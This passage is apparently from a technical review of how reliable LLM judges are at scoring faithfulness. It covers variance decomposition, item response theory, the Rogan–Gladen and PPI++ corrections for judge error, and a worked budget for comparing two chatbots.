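Differences between the texts accounted for 74% of the variation in sentiment scores but only 4% of the variation in a seemingly mechanical measure, the proportion of words that are specific names, dates or amounts. The median count of these items ranged from 12 to 100 across models. The models also miscounted the total words, and some gave about a tenth of the true figure while one gave more than double. Substituting the true word count raised the average rank correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47. A faithfulness score is also one count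 divided by another, so a program should do that arithmetic instead of the judge.

### The limit that extra items can't pass

Anand's measure of reliability is the share of the variance in systems' average scores that comes from consistent differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited items, it approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

On MT-Bench, the limit was 0.60 for all nine judges, including an older model and a deliberately weak one. For the six current models it was 0.798, just below the conventional standard of 0.8, and on the other three sets of items it ranged from 0.83 to 0.93. One good judge can therefore be enough to rank a wide range of systems.

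Similar systems are much harder to separate. One judge would put neighbours in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time. The MDD on MT-Bench was 0.63 points with 30 items and still 0.54 with the full 80. All 17 published improvements on MT-Bench that Anand found were smaller than 0.54 points. But these thresholds come from the nine-judge set, so a team using only current judges could probably detect smaller differences.

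Changing the task helped more than adding items. When Anand used MT-Bench's own instructions, its wider scale and its reference answers for some questions, the single-judge limit rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Anand made the three changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. If the reference answers did, faithfulness judges may be more reliable than judges of general quality, because they always have a source to check against.

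Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the limit to 0.986, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A team could ask judges which of two answers the source supports better, as long as it runs every comparison in both orders.

Anand also analysed one quality rating from SummEval and found that adding judges and items improved reliability more than accuracy. Going from one judge and ten items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Anand does not say which rating this was, so it may not have been faithfulness to the article.

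### Wordings and repeats

Repeated runs added little variation in either study that tested them. In Messing's safety data, they contributed less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in the average score. Three judges and three wordings, with one run each, cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording. Using all five wordings and eight runs reduced it by only another 5% and took 120 times as many judge calls as the one-judge, one-wording setup. Anand also found that one run per answer was best at every budget considered. These findings apply to average scores, and voting across repeated runs can still improve an individual verdict.

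Judges can also look more consistent than they are when repeated requests return saved replies. In Anand's study, this at first happened with 99.8% of the repeated requests, which would have made the judges appear perfectly consistent.

Even a little noise can matter when systems have similar scores. *MÖVE*, which measures faithfulness, had its judge score 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average score on each measure were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

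Wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variation in Messing's safety data, but the interaction between wording and judge contributed 12.4%. The average effect of wording was small because different judges reacted to different wordings, which fits the large differences between judges in *JudgeSense*. A faulty wording can have a much larger effect. One version of Messing's multiple-choice prompt didn't tell models to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the share of uncertainty due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

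Neither Messing nor Anand estimated how much a wording favours one system over another, so a team comparing systems would have to measure that itself.

### What item response theory adds

Generalizability theory uses one error variance for all answers, although judges are usually less consistent on borderline ones. Item response theory instead models the probability of each verdict. For a judge with two labels, the chance of accepting a text of quality $\theta$ is

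$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta)}}$$

The threshold $\beta$ is the quality at which the judge accepts half the time, so a strict judge has a high $\beta$. The slope $\alpha$ measures how sharply the judge's acceptance rate rises with quality. A strict but discerning judge with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ would accept 2% of texts with quality $\theta = -1$ and 98% of those with $\theta = 3$. An erratic judge with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$ would accept 27% and 73% of the same texts. A team could correct for the strict judge's high threshold, but it would need many more verdicts from the erratic judge to learn as much about the texts' quality.

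Choi and colleagues use a version of this model for rating scales, with a threshold for each score. Each wording of the instructions has its own slope and thresholds, but the model treats the quality of a text as the same across wordings. It also gives a reliability coefficient, which compares the spread of the estimated qualities with the uncertainty of each estimate. The coefficient ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.91 for GPT-4o when they judged whether summaries were consistent with their articles. It was between 0.70 and 0.73 for all seven judges when they judged whether conversational replies were grounded in the facts provided.

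Choi and colleagues interpret a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu (2026) objects in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that the coefficient also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. If nearly all the summaries are faithful, even a good judge has little variation to detect. The seven judges scored the same summaries, so the texts alone can't explain the gap between Gemini and GPT-4o, but they could affect whether either model reaches 0.7.

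Zhu demonstrates the problem with a related statistic, KR-20, which measures whether the lines of a checklist tend to rank answers the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-line checklists of scientific facts. This resembles a faithfulness check, with the answer as the source and each line as a claim. KR-20 was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct labels, so a judge that made no mistakes would have scored almost the same. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

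Two other statistics that need no human labels, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, were also poor guides to whether a judge correctly passes or fails an answer. With a pass mark of five facts out of ten, Haiku's decisions were right 92.8% of the time. The two statistics were 0.60 and 0.81 for Haiku's labels, and 0.54 and 0.78 for the correct labels. Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic for the correct labels too, and reporting the judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

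### Correcting a constant lean

Haiku accepted 10.4% of the facts that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Nearly all its mistakes made the answers look better, which a single accuracy figure would not show. Collecting more verdicts would average out random variation but not this bias. People can be biased too, like the stricter medical student in the study by Liao and colleagues.

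Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an overall rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether recommended products exist in a shop's catalogue. Its judge made eight errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the measured rate by only 4 percentage points.

If a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the overall rate. As with the judges on ExpertQA, the reported error rate is $E = \pi u + (1-\pi)(1-s)$, where $\pi$ is the true rate, $u$ the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags (its sensitivity) and $s$ the share of supported claims that it accepts (its specificity). Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

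$$\hat\pi = \frac{E+s-1}{u+s-1}$$

Suppose the judge flags 12% of the claims, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{0.12+0.95-1}{0.80+0.95-1} = \frac{0.07}{0.75} \approx 9.3\%$$

Out of 1,000 claims, about 93 are unsupported. The judge catches 75 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the 907 supported ones, so it flags 120 claims in all. The correction gives a better estimate of how many claims are unsupported, but it doesn't show which flags are wrong.

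In practice, a team has to estimate $u$ and $s$ from human labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance. With $n$ judged claims and human labels for $m_1$ unsupported and $m_0$ supported claims, it is

$$\frac{\dfrac{E(1-E)}{n}+\pi^2\dfrac{u(1-u)}{m_1}+(1-\pi)^2\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_0}}{(u+s-1)^2}$$

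If the judge checks 1,000 claims and people label another 100 chosen at random, about nine of the 100 will be unsupported. The 95% interval for the corrected rate is then about ±6.8 percentage points. The 100 human labels alone would give ±5.7 points, so the corrected rate can be less precise than one estimated without the judge.

Lee and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by choosing which claims to label. They start with about ten of each kind, then concentrate their labelling on the kind that adds more to the uncertainty. In this example, that kind is supported claims, because even a small false-alarm rate affects most of the total.

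A method called PPI++ starts from the error rate $\bar Y$ in the human-labelled sample. It adjusts that rate according to how often the judge flags claims in the full set ($E$) and in the labelled sample ($E_L$):

$$\hat\pi = \bar Y + \lambda\,(E - E_L)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the judge's verdicts correlate strongly with the human labels. With the best $\lambda$, the same 100 labels would give about ±4.4 points.

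With few labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled examples of films missing from one catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch where people had confirmed 23, so the formula gives zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

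### When the correction makes a comparison worse

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled claims as on the claims it is used to judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs.

Suppose that chatbots A and B each produce unsupported claims 10% of the time. The judge catches 80% of each chatbot's unsupported claims but wrongly flags 5% of A's supported claims and 10% of B's, perhaps because B paraphrases more.

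| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Rate the judge reports | 12.5% | 17% | 4.5 points |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 10% | 16% | 6 points |

Using A's error rates for both chatbots makes the false gap larger, because the formula divides the mismatch by $u+s-1$, which is 0.75 here. For a weak judge with $u+s-1 = 0.2$, the formula would multiply the mismatch by five.

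Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large mismatches in practice. Two judges checked the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known answers. This tests judgements of factuality, not faithfulness. The table gives $u+s-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one.

| Judge | Subject | Gemma's answers | Qwen's answers |
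|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Maths | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Maths | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Error rates measured on maths would be badly wrong for biology, as would rates measured on Qwen's biology answers if applied to Gemma's. One biology comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong model first with high confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough mismatch in error rates made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one.

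Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction to PPI++ because it still works when the share of errors differs between the new claims and the labelled ones, which can bias PPI++. But it works in that case only if the judge's verdicts depend on whether a claim is correct, and not on its style, subject or author. Fiedler's results show that this condition does not always hold. A team therefore needs human labels from every system it compares and every domain for which it wants a separate result.

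### A budget for comparing two systems

Suppose a team has $700 to compare the faithfulness of two chatbots. Scoring one answer costs 5 cents with a judge and $4 with a person. These prices and the variances are invented. The variances are the same as in the earlier example, with $\sigma_{sw}^2 = 2$ added for wordings that favour one system.

| Part of the design | Choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 300 questions, which both chatbots answer | – |
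| Judges | Four different models, each scoring all 600 answers once | $120 |
| Wordings | Three, with one assigned at random to each question and used for both chatbots | No extra cost |
| Repeats | A second run on 100 answers, with saved replies turned off | $20 |
| Human labels | Both answers to 60 questions chosen at random | $480 |
| Check on the labels | A second person scores 20 of those answers | $80 |

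Without the human labels, the error variance would be

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{400}{300}+\frac{16}{4}+\frac{2}{3}+\frac{200}{1200}+\frac{100}{1200} = 6.25$$

and the MDD would be 6.9 points. If the team instead spent the whole $700 on one judge with one wording, it could cover 7,000 questions, but the MDD would be 11.8 points.

The human labels correct for any bias the judges have towards one chatbot, even a bias that all four share. Suppose the judges put A ahead of B by 9 points over all 300 questions. On the 60 questions with human labels, they put A ahead by 8 points, but people put A ahead by only 3. The judges' estimate of A's lead was 5 points too high on those questions, so the corrected lead is $9-5 = 4$ points. This is the PPI++ formula with $\lambda = 1$. The annotators should not see the judges' scores or know which chatbot wrote each answer.

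The precision of that result depends on how closely the judges follow people on individual questions. If the gap between their two measurements of A's lead has a standard deviation of 20 points from question to question, and is unrelated to the true lead, the 95% interval is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times400}{300}+20^2\left(\frac{1}{60}-\frac{1}{300}\right)} \approx \pm 5.5 \text{ points}$$

The judges' 9-point lead would have counted as significant, but the corrected lead of 4 points does not.

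Spending all $700 on human labels would cover 87 questions and give an interval of ±5.9 points, so judges this inaccurate add little. If the standard deviation were 10 points instead of 20, the interval with judges would shrink to ±3.9. The team should therefore label a small pilot sample before dividing the rest of the money, and spend more of it on human labels if the judges are inaccurate.
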